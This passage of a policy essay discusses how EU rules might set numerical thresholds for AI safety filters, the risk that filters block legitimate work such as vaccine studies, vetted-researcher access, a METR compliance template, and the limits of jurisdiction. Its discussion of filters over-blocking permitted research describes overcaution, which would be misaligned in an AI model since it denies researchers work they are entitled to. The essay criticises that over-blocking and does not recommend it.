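A numerical minimum would also block some legitimate work, and the users affected could not turn to another provider. Legislators are more likely to hear about an attack that a filter missed than about a vaccine study that it delayed, so they would probably set the number too high. They could guard against this by setting limits on false positives as well as missed attacks, and by allowing companies to give verified researchers more access. The Code already lists access for vetted users among its examples of safeguards.

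A free template from METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, should make compliance cheaper for smaller developers. It also shows the weakness of rules about process, since a company can fill in a section on how it decides which risks to accept without making its filter any stricter.

The hardest problem is that providers and attackers can be anywhere. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells there, but it has little power over one that doesn't, and an attacker outside Europe can use that company's model against Europeans. A company may also apply the stricter filter only where the law demands it, much as X did with Grok's images of real people in January. This can protect people from images made by users in their own country, but it is nearly useless against a pathogen, which can spread from wherever somebody made it.
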